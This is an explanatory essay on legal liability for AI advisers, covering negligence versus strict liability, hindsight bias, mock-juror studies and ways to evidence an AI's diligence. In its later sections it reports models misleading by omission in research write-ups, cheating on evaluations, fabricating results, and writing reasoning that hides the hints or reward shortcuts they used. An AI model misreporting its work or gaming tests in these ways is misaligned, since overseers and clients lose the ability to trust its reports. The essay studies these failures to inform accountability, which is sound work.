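Clients also affect the risk, for instance by forgetting to mention a medicine they take. Clients who bear their own losses have a reason to be thorough, and so do clients under strict liability if carelessness costs them their claims. But strict liability gives them no reason to ask fewer questions, since someone else pays for the errors that remain. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can fully solve this problem, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity.

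### When a court cannot see the check

The table assumes that a court can tell whether the provider made the first check. If the court can't, a provider under a negligence rule can save $1 by skipping the check and still claim to have been careful. The total cost then rises from $6 to $10, and clients bear all of the increase.

A small chance of discovery may not be enough to make the provider run the check. If a court would find out about the missing check in one case in twenty, the provider expects to pay 5% of $10, or 50 cents, which is less than the $1 the check costs. On these figures, running the check saves the provider money only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

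Under strict liability, the provider pays $10 without the check and $6 with it, whatever the court can see. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, regards this as one of strict liability's main advantages. Under a negligence rule, a construction firm might keep using an old crane because it would be hard to prove that the firm clearly needed a new one. If the firm had to pay for every crane accident, it would compare the cost of a new crane with the accidents the new crane would prevent. Shavell quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested in 1881 that the safest way to secure care may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

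Courts can also demand too much. Suppose a court wrongly believes that the second check would cut errors from 1% to 0.3%. The check would then prevent $3.50 of harm for $3, so the court would call the provider negligent for leaving it out. The provider would rather pay $4 for both checks than $1 for one check and $5 in damages. It adds the second check, which costs more than it saves, and the total cost rises from $6 to $7.50.

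But strict liability works only if clients notice their losses and claim for them. If just one in ten does, a provider that runs no checks expects to pay $1 per answer. The first check would cost $1 and save only 50 cents of that, so the provider would skip it. People who get a bad result from an AI adviser may never find out that the answer was wrong, particularly if it was about something like a pension.

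### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Many legal scholars want AI developers to face strict liability or something close to it. Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of a negligence standard for the general-purpose models that power chatbots. He writes about American law, and some of his examples are disasters far larger than a wrong answer to one client, but most of his arguments also apply to advice.

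Developers receive only part of the benefit their systems create. Suppose a patient asks about the safe dose of a common medicine. The answer is worth $8 to him, but the provider earns only $2 from it through his subscription. Under negligence, the provider spends $1 on the first check, so it will answer. Under strict liability, the answer costs the provider $6, so it will train the system to refuse such questions, even though the answer is worth $2 more than its full cost. Ramakrishnan thinks many useful answers about health could disappear this way.

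An old reply is that a business should close if it can't pay for the damage it does, as an English court said of dangerous machines in 1880. Ramakrishnan answers that real markets do not work so neatly, and that liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market. Shavell and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the dosage question, because the developer would still expect to lose money on it. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers, which would take much expertise, and no legislature is likely to try it soon.

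A provider that charges for each answer could cover its liability and still find customers, because the patient would pay $6 for an answer worth $8. The argument from lost benefits is therefore strongest for free and flat-rate chatbots, and weaker for a drug checker that a hospital buys at a price reflecting its risks.

Proof is a harder problem for defenders of negligence, because clients can't see inside the developer's business. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness without further evidence when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. He suggests that a medical chatbot might count as malfunctioning if it invents plainly false information, but not if it offers a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. On that distinction, missing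 a drug interaction listed in every reference looks like a malfunction, but recommending a pension option that later does badly does not.

Ramakrishnan accepts that this moves negligence some way towards strict liability. Some scholars would object that requiring claimants to prove fault benefits the public, because claimants uncover documents about what happened inside the company. Ramakrishnan doubts that it is fair to burden someone who has a good claim for the public's sake. He also points out that families suing OpenAI over suicides have already alleged that it rushed its safety testing, presumably because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

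A client who proves carelessness must also show that it caused his loss. In the running example, the first check would have caught half of the errors. A client who knows only that the provider skipped it can't show that it would probably have caught his own error, because the odds are even. Someone could find out by rerunning the check on the client's question, if the provider kept a copy. If every claim failed for lack of this proof, the provider could skip the check without ever paying damages. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would relax the burden of proof, as they have for people who can't prove that they would have obeyed a warning they were never given.

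He also admits that American negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. He would extend it to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. The law could instead cover behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, which might help the woman of 62 if a system misread her pension documents. Neither extension would help her much if the system only made a poor recommendation.

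His argument about insolvency supports the opposite conclusion from Shavell's argument about hidden checks. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of paying for a disaster may not make it careful enough. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. With no safety regime, the risk of that damage is 2%. The table shows what three regimes would cost the developer under strict liability.

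| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected liability, capped at $5 billion | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer would choose the basic regime, even though moving to the comprehensive one would cost $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected damage. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence standard works better because a careful developer can avoid all liability and stay in business.

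On his figures, this is only partly right. If a court would accept the advanced regime as careful, the developer pays $50 million for it and saves $10 million compared with the basic one. But if the court insists on the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer is better off choosing the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. Unless damage to its reputation changes the sums, neither rule can make a company spend $200 million to protect $5 billion from a 2% risk.

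A provider of ordinary advice could face a smaller version of this problem. If one defect costs 100,000 clients $500 each, the bill is $50 million, which would ruin many small companies. Compulsory insurance could help under either rule.

The last dispute is about activity levels, which here means whether a developer can be liable for releasing a model at all. Weil argues that a negligence court asks only which extra precautions the developer should have taken, so if nobody knows how to prevent a failure, the developer escapes liability for the release. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour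 was impossible to predict or prevent.

That seems a good answer for a model that nobody should have released. It does not cover the ordinary case in Shavell's article, where a careful provider offers a worthwhile product but each answer still costs clients $5. Courts are unlikely to find the provider negligent for giving too many answers, just as they do not tell drivers to make fewer trips.

### What a hundred thousand answers can show

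A court that can't observe a check directly may still be able to see its effects. Ramakrishnan notes that courts already consider the overall fatality rates of a line of cars when deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent. An AI adviser can produce far more evidence of this kind than any one pharmacist.

Suppose one system gets 2% of its answers wrong and another gets 4% wrong. Over 100 answers, they would average two and four errors respectively, but chance can easily hide the difference. If errors are independent, the better system has about a 14% chance of making four or more, and the worse one has about a 23% chance of making two or fewer. A client who compared them on 100 questions might well choose the less accurate one.

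Two systems with error rates of 2% and 4% will make about 2,000 and 4,000 errors in 100,000 answers each. Chance will rarely move either figure by more than 200, which is too little to confuse the two. An investigator could instead mark a random sample of 2,000 answers from each system. The samples would contain about 40 and 80 errors, which is normally enough to tell the systems apart.

The same method can reveal a missing check. A provider that makes the first check in the running example should have about 1,000 errors in 100,000 answers. If an audit finds 2,000, the provider either skipped the check or ran one that doesn't work. The court can then ask which of these happened, so a record of results becomes evidence about diligence. Diamantis's test, discussed in the previous section, would make such a record the standard.

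The mix of questions has to be similar, and errors that share a cause can occur together. If one faulty entry in a drug database produces 500 wrong answers in a week, an investigator can learn about only one mistake from them, though it affected 500 people.

The provider usually holds the records, and Ramakrishnan warns that companies may avoid looking for risks because claimants can use what they find. Thorough testing gives a developer evidence of its care, but also evidence that it knew about any danger it found. He does not think strict liability would solve this, because proof of knowledge can still increase damages, and proof that the product caused harm becomes even more costly to the company when a claimant has to show nothing else. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

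None of this works unless someone can tell which answers were wrong. An auditor can check 2,000 drug answers against current references in a few weeks. Pension outcomes take so long to appear that the provider would have replaced the system many times before she could count them. She could count false statements about what each scheme guarantees, but she would have no reference for checking the recommendations, and experienced advisers might disagree about them. Checking many answers reduces the effect of chance, but people can still disagree about what counts as an error.

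### Judging a decision after it has gone wrong

Under a process duty, a court is supposed to ignore what the adviser could not have known. Experiments suggest that people find this difficult.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) describes five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students rated decisions like this more highly when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both cases. This effect is called outcome bias. Students who were asked about it said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

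Outcomes can be useful evidence about a decision when an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death might suggest that his doctor had overlooked something. But in these studies the students already had the relevant facts, so the outcome should not have changed their view of the doctor's thinking.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Some participants imagined a hearing before any accident and decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others imagined a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the same precaution. In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. A third group judged the flood in hindsight after receiving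 material meant to counteract the bias, but the material made no significant difference.

A careful provider may therefore be less safe under negligence than the earlier table suggests. Suppose that, after an error, hindsight leads courts to find the provider negligent for skipping the second check 70% of the time. With only the first check, the provider expects to pay $1 for the check and 70% of $5 in damages, or $4.50. Both checks together cost $4, so the provider will add the second even though it is wasteful. Strict liability avoids this distortion because the court doesn't ask what the provider should have foreseen.

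Hindsight bias may be worst for questions like the pension one, where luck strongly affects the result. Someone who reads that the woman of 62 ran out of money at 83 may think the danger was obvious, though it depended on how long she lived. There is less room for hindsight bias with a listed drug interaction, because the entry in the reference work was the same before and after the patient fell ill.

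### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists have also studied how the expectation of being judged affects people's work. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported two experiments in which people judged probabilities. Some expected to explain how they had reached their judgements, and others expected to answer only for the accuracy of those judgements. Accountability for the method generally improved people's judgement, but accountability for accuracy did not bring the same benefit.

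Later work found limits to that advantage. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga ran three studies, published in 2011, in which people learned to predict something from several clues. Holding people accountable for their method helped when each clue added a separate amount to the answer, but gave no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Pension advice often involves clues that depend on each other. Poor health, for instance, usually favours a lump sum, but less so if the pension would also pay an income to the client's widower.

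A much longer experiment, published in 2017, pointed in the other direction. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for their accuracy forecast more accurately than those who answered for their method, and their lead grew over time. Those who answered for their method were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. A third group, who answered for both, were more accurate than the method group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

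Unlike people taking a single laboratory test, the forecasters in the tournament soon learned from events where they had gone wrong. People who are judged on results can improve if the results arrive in time to learn from. Staff at a company that supplies a drug checker get that kind of feedback, but staff at one that supplies a pension adviser mostly don't. All these experiments were on people, so they are evidence of how engineers and professionals might respond to each standard, but not of how a model would respond to training on its methods or its results.

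### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, so doctors who use AI have to consider how jurors would judge them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge an invented case. A doctor consults the hospital's AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

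Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). These are the average ratings.

| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
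| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In all three groups, the doctor who accepted standard advice fared best. The doctor who rejected it, going against both the AI and normal practice, fared worst. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, whether the doctor followed the advice made little difference. These results give little support to some legal scholars' fear that doctors would be punished for accepting unorthodox advice from an AI.

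The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points among Americans in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited people through different companies.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors. The doctors were more lenient than the public. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 6.03 to a colleague who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it, and they thought accepting unusual advice was just as reasonable as accepting standard advice. All the participants judged one cancer case without hearing witnesses or discussing it with other jurors, and they gave ratings rather than verdicts.

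If juries do think this way, doctors have a reason to agree with the machine. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes this incentive with a simple model of an AI system that gives no reasons. A doctor bears no loss for agreeing with the system when it is right or disagreeing when it is wrong. A doctor who wrongly agrees shares the blame with the system's manufacturer, while one who wrongly disagrees bears the full loss.

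Suppose the loss is $100,000, and the doctor pays half of it if she wrongly agrees with the system but all of it if she wrongly disagrees. After examining the patient, she thinks the system has a 40% chance of being right. Agreeing has an expected cost of 60% of $50,000, or $30,000. Disagreeing has an expected cost of 40% of $100,000, or $40,000. She protects herself by agreeing, even though she thinks the system is probably wrong. With these payments, agreeing is cheaper whenever the system has more than a one in three chance of being right. Wei and colleagues call this a possible new form of defensive medicine, and argue that systems should explain their conclusions so that doctors can assess them. The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which stop many doctors from acting like this.

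A study of radiologists' legal liability found a similar pressure. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2 Minute Medicine, 2025) reports that when a radiologist missed a brain bleed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed and 50.0% if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. The figure fell to 34.0% when the AI had missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that giving jurors the error rates "made them more radiologist friendly", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

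In Bernstein and colleagues' next experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding in a scan that an AI system had flagged as abnormal. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

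A process duty is meant to reward steps like reading a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, which may well make a radiologist more independent. But both radiologists in the story reached the same wrong conclusion, and the experiment did not test whether a second reading catches more bleeds. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce a practice's liability. If a second reading turns out to catch very few extra bleeds, hospitals might still pay for it, just as a provider might pay for a wasteful second check.

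*It's still 100% on me* (2026) studied how physicians would want AI tools to work. The physicians said that a drug recommendation tool should help them explain their reasoning to patients, and that a record of the explanation could protect them from liability.

Blame can also move towards the person who was harmed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US participants two cases each, from a set of four that included one about an AI-generated weight-loss plan. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the other three.

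In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it, part of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. Suppose a juror first gives the AI 20% of the fault and then moves half of that to a victim who lost $100,000. Where damages fall in proportion to the victim's fault, the victim receives $10,000 less. In the few US states where any fault by the victim defeats the claim, the same change could mean that the company owes the victim nothing.

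## What could prove that an AI adviser was diligent

A provider can profit from skipping a check if nobody can tell whether it ran. A process duty for AI advisers therefore needs evidence that people outside the company can trust. The system's own account of its work is the weakest evidence. Evidence is stronger when the provider has less control over it and when others can more easily repeat the work and compare the results.

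### The system's own account

If the AI adviser tells the 62-year-old woman that it has read her scheme's rules and carefully compared both options, that doesn't prove it did either. Language models learn from human writing, and people who recommend something often write that they have checked it, so a model can make the same claim without opening a document.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an example in October 2026 of AI models giving an incomplete account of their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training AI. The better model achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had made with a method neither model had seen. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so a lucky run could make a useless method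 look good. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups misled by omission, though they weren't directly untrue. They described the new methods in detail but left out that the methods did little or came from earlier work. An AI pension adviser could do the same by accurately listing four things it checked and not mentioning that it never asked about the client's health.

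The full transcripts of the models' work were more revealing. Both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 had described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 reports related behaviour, including the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, according to the trade publication R&D World.

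### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives an investigator more to examine than a model's assurance that it was diligent, because the reasoning may show a missing question or an arithmetic mistake. But it proves diligence only if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that relies on a coincidental pattern in its data and then writes a persuasive clinical argument that doesn't mention the pattern.

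Anthropic's 2025 study of this problem, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

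Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download and run. They acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but even the best model did not acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten.

Clients often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. Counting words is crude, because a model can mention the source of a hint, such as a professor, without admitting that it followed the hint. But a gap this large still suggests that a provider who keeps only the answers discards useful evidence.

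Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such tests confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. Any explanation in words leaves out some of what happened inside the model. They drew 16 explanations for each question, and for one small model, at least one explanation mentioned the professor's hint in nearly 90% of cases. The figure stayed below 50% for two other models, and drawing more explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

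The objection is fair as a point about how models work, but it is less helpful to a client, because her file will contain one explanation, not sixteen. If the adviser's answer changed because she mentioned that her brother-in-law would take the money, and the explanation omits this, she can't find that out by reading it.

Written reasoning is more useful for proving carelessness than for proving care. If the system writes that it doesn't know the client's health and will assume the client is healthy, that is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the absence of such a line proves little.

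### Correct answers with faulty steps

A model can reach a correct answer through mistaken steps. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training models on school mathematics problems. One rewarded correct final answers, and the other used people's judgements of each step. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, but the models needed feedback on the steps, or an automatic imitation of it, to reason correctly. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

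Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people judged about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. The researchers trained one model to recognise correct final answers and another to recognise correct steps, then had each choose from many attempted solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the other.

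A pension adviser could make a similar mistake. Suppose it leaves out both inflation and investment returns when it works out how long £250,000 will last. If returns match inflation, the two errors cancel out and it correctly concludes that the money will run out when the client is about 83. The same method would give the wrong answer for a client whose investments beat inflation by 3% a year.

Many later reasoning models learned largely from rewards for correct final answers, which are easier to check. Young suggests that this may explain why influences go unmentioned in visible answers, since rewarding only the answer does not encourage full explanations. Consistent with this, Anthropic's study found that when training led models to exploit shortcuts to a reward, their reasoning mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

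Researchers have since returned to rewarding steps, this time in systems that search and write reports. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains research agents with rewards for their intermediate work, and gives a citation full marks only if the sources directly support every important part of the claim. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) checks citations in layers. A claim passes the first layer if it cites a real document on the right subject, even if it exaggerates what the document contains. Later layers are meant to catch the exaggeration.

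These methods can make the written steps more accurate, but an accurate step may not have affected the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed individual steps from models' reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer on their own, and removing a step improved the predictions about as often as it worsened them.

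### Citations

A citation gives the client a source to check outside the system. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists three questions to ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do.

Most sources that AI advisers cite now exist. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that only 1–2% of the cited links were invented. Invented legal cases still reach the courts, but a lawyer or a simple program can detect one by looking it up.

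A bigger problem is that cited sources often don't support the claims. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Of the overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

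Exact quotations are limited proof of diligence because they may support only part of a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them the relevant sections of official guidelines, and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For the best models, the share of claims fully supported was 72–78%. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim. For example, a pension adviser might state that a pension rises with prices and quote a booklet that says only that it "increases each April".

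When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections Claude Opus 5 had been given, they often found the missing support and could raise the model's share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Many of the claims were therefore sound, but a busy doctor could not have confirmed them from the quotations alone.

Measured rates of unsupported claims vary widely with the task and the strictness of the marking. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from four leading developers added unsupported claims at rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when given the source document. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), cites a study of 98,020 claims in which about 11% lacked sufficient support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which covers difficult biomedical research questions, 37.4% of 4,649 citations to real papers fully supported the claim,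 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

A citation can support a claim without showing how the system reached it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether its statement came from the cited passage. The model may remember a fact from training and then cite a page that happens to agree. The user can still check the page, but the citation does not prove that the system consulted it before answering.

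Good citation also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. Amani and colleagues found that claims unsupported by any retrieved page were less factual on average, but they compared individual claims. Agnoli and colleagues compared whole answers, which can be well sourced and still leave out what a patient most needs to know.

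### Logs of searches and tool use

Most AI advisers run inside ordinary software that carries out their searches, opens files and does calculations. That software can log each action with its time and result. Unlike a written explanation, the log doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did. If an adviser told a patient that it had checked his two drugs in a current reference, but a complete log contains no such lookup, the statement was false.

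Logs can also be used to compare how often systems search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 requests to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. But more searching did not always produce better answers. On the requests where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factual accuracy averaged 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 on the same requests with search turned off. Claude averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. A court that measured diligence by counting searches could therefore give an adviser credit for searches that did not improve its answers.

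A detailed log can show where an error began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three research systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. One agent may summarise web pages, another may turn the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, may write the report. The researchers compared each agent's output with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of these were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation errors.

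This matters legally because different companies may supply different parts of an AI adviser. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to map how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another before dividing up responsibility, and much of the information for that map would come from logs. The tracing isn't yet precise enough to settle a case by itself, since the automatic labels used by Hirsch and colleagues matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

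A log shows that the system opened a document, but not that the document affected the advice. The log also belongs to the provider, who could lose or alter it. To make edits detectable, the provider could calculate a short code from each log that would change if anyone edited the file, and lodge the code with an outside body on the same day. The provider should also keep copies of the pages the system read. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* mentions a study in which 27.1% of cited web addresses could not be collected, because the pages had gone, were inaccessible or did not contain text.

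### Running the question again with one fact changed

A professional can test advice before passing it on by changing the client's details, and an investigator can do the same afterwards to gather evidence. For example, the investigator could rerun the woman's conversation with a serious illness in place of good health to find out whether the system used what she had told it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with medical exam questions. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, kept reasoning about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer.

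Most of the models were small or old, so that figure may be lower for today's best systems. Two doctors also reviewed 197 of the altered questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. It is more worrying that the models' reasoning often didn't mention the new fact.

The test is useful only if the investigator chooses some facts that should change the advice and others that should not. A terminal illness should usually make the lump sum more attractive, while the client's surname should make no difference. The system is unstable if its advice changes in both cases, and is ignoring the client's circumstances if it changes in neither.

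One repeat is not enough, because models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a system recommends keeping the pension nine times in ten, regardless of the client's health. One run for a healthy client and one for a sick client will still disagree 18% of the time by chance. But if the system recommended keeping the pension in 18 of 20 runs for the healthy client and 5 of 20 for the sick one, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

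The method gives stronger evidence than a log because it tests cause and effect, and someone other than the provider can carry it out. But if the provider has since changed the model, its instructions or its sources, the system may behave differently for an investigator than it did when it gave the advice.

### Tests before release and errors afterwards

A provider needs tests before release and a count of errors in real use to show how often a system goes wrong, because evidence about one conversation can't show that. Together, the tests and the count can also show whether managers knew about a fault and what they did about it.

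One useful test is whether a system admits when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

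These rates cover only the questions that a system does not answer correctly. If two systems each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, one that guesses on 59% of the other 300 gives 177 false answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives 12. A system that rarely guesses could still be a poor adviser if it answered very few questions correctly. But a provider that chose a model with a high guessing rate for a drug checker should be able to show what it did to stop the guesses from reaching patients.

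Test results can be hard to interpret when a model cheats. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, tried to measure the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long a person would take. The model often cheated. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A provider that published only the higher figure would be very misleading.

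The tests may be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch AI reviewed AI benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge another four. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes tests of AI research on the same grounds. A high score on tax questions would therefore be weak evidence that a system gives sound pension recommendations.

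Published studies may also concern an older product. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of 18,574 academic papers, found that the gap between the models researchers tested and the best available models almost tripled from 2023 to 2026. In the first months of 2026, papers most often tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A hospital that relies on such a paper has evidence about a system it probably doesn't use.

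Monitoring after release avoids this problem because it covers the current version and real clients. The outcomes of pension recommendations arrive too late, so a reviewer would have to look at the reasoning and the facts behind each recommendation.

### Independent audit

An independent auditor can combine all of this evidence and is less likely than the provider to overlook something embarrassing to the provider. Epoch's researchers could correct the models' claims because they had both the transcripts and the write-ups, and because they checked the results themselves.

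The auditor has to choose which conversations to review. Suppose an AI adviser fails to ask about health in 5% of its pension conversations. An auditor who draws 60 conversations at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the provider picks the 60, finding no omissions is very weak evidence of diligence. The auditor also needs the raw logs, permission to rerun conversations with altered facts, and enough knowledge of pensions to notice when the adviser failed to ask a relevant question.

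Audits fail when the auditor depends on the provider for fees or access. Outsiders may also be unable to see what an auditor relied on. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls the redaction unfortunate. If an audit of an AI adviser were similarly redacted, clients would have to trust the auditor much as they had trusted the provider.

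### A human signature

Many firms will want to prove diligence by showing that a qualified person approved the advice. How much this proves depends on what the person did before approving it.

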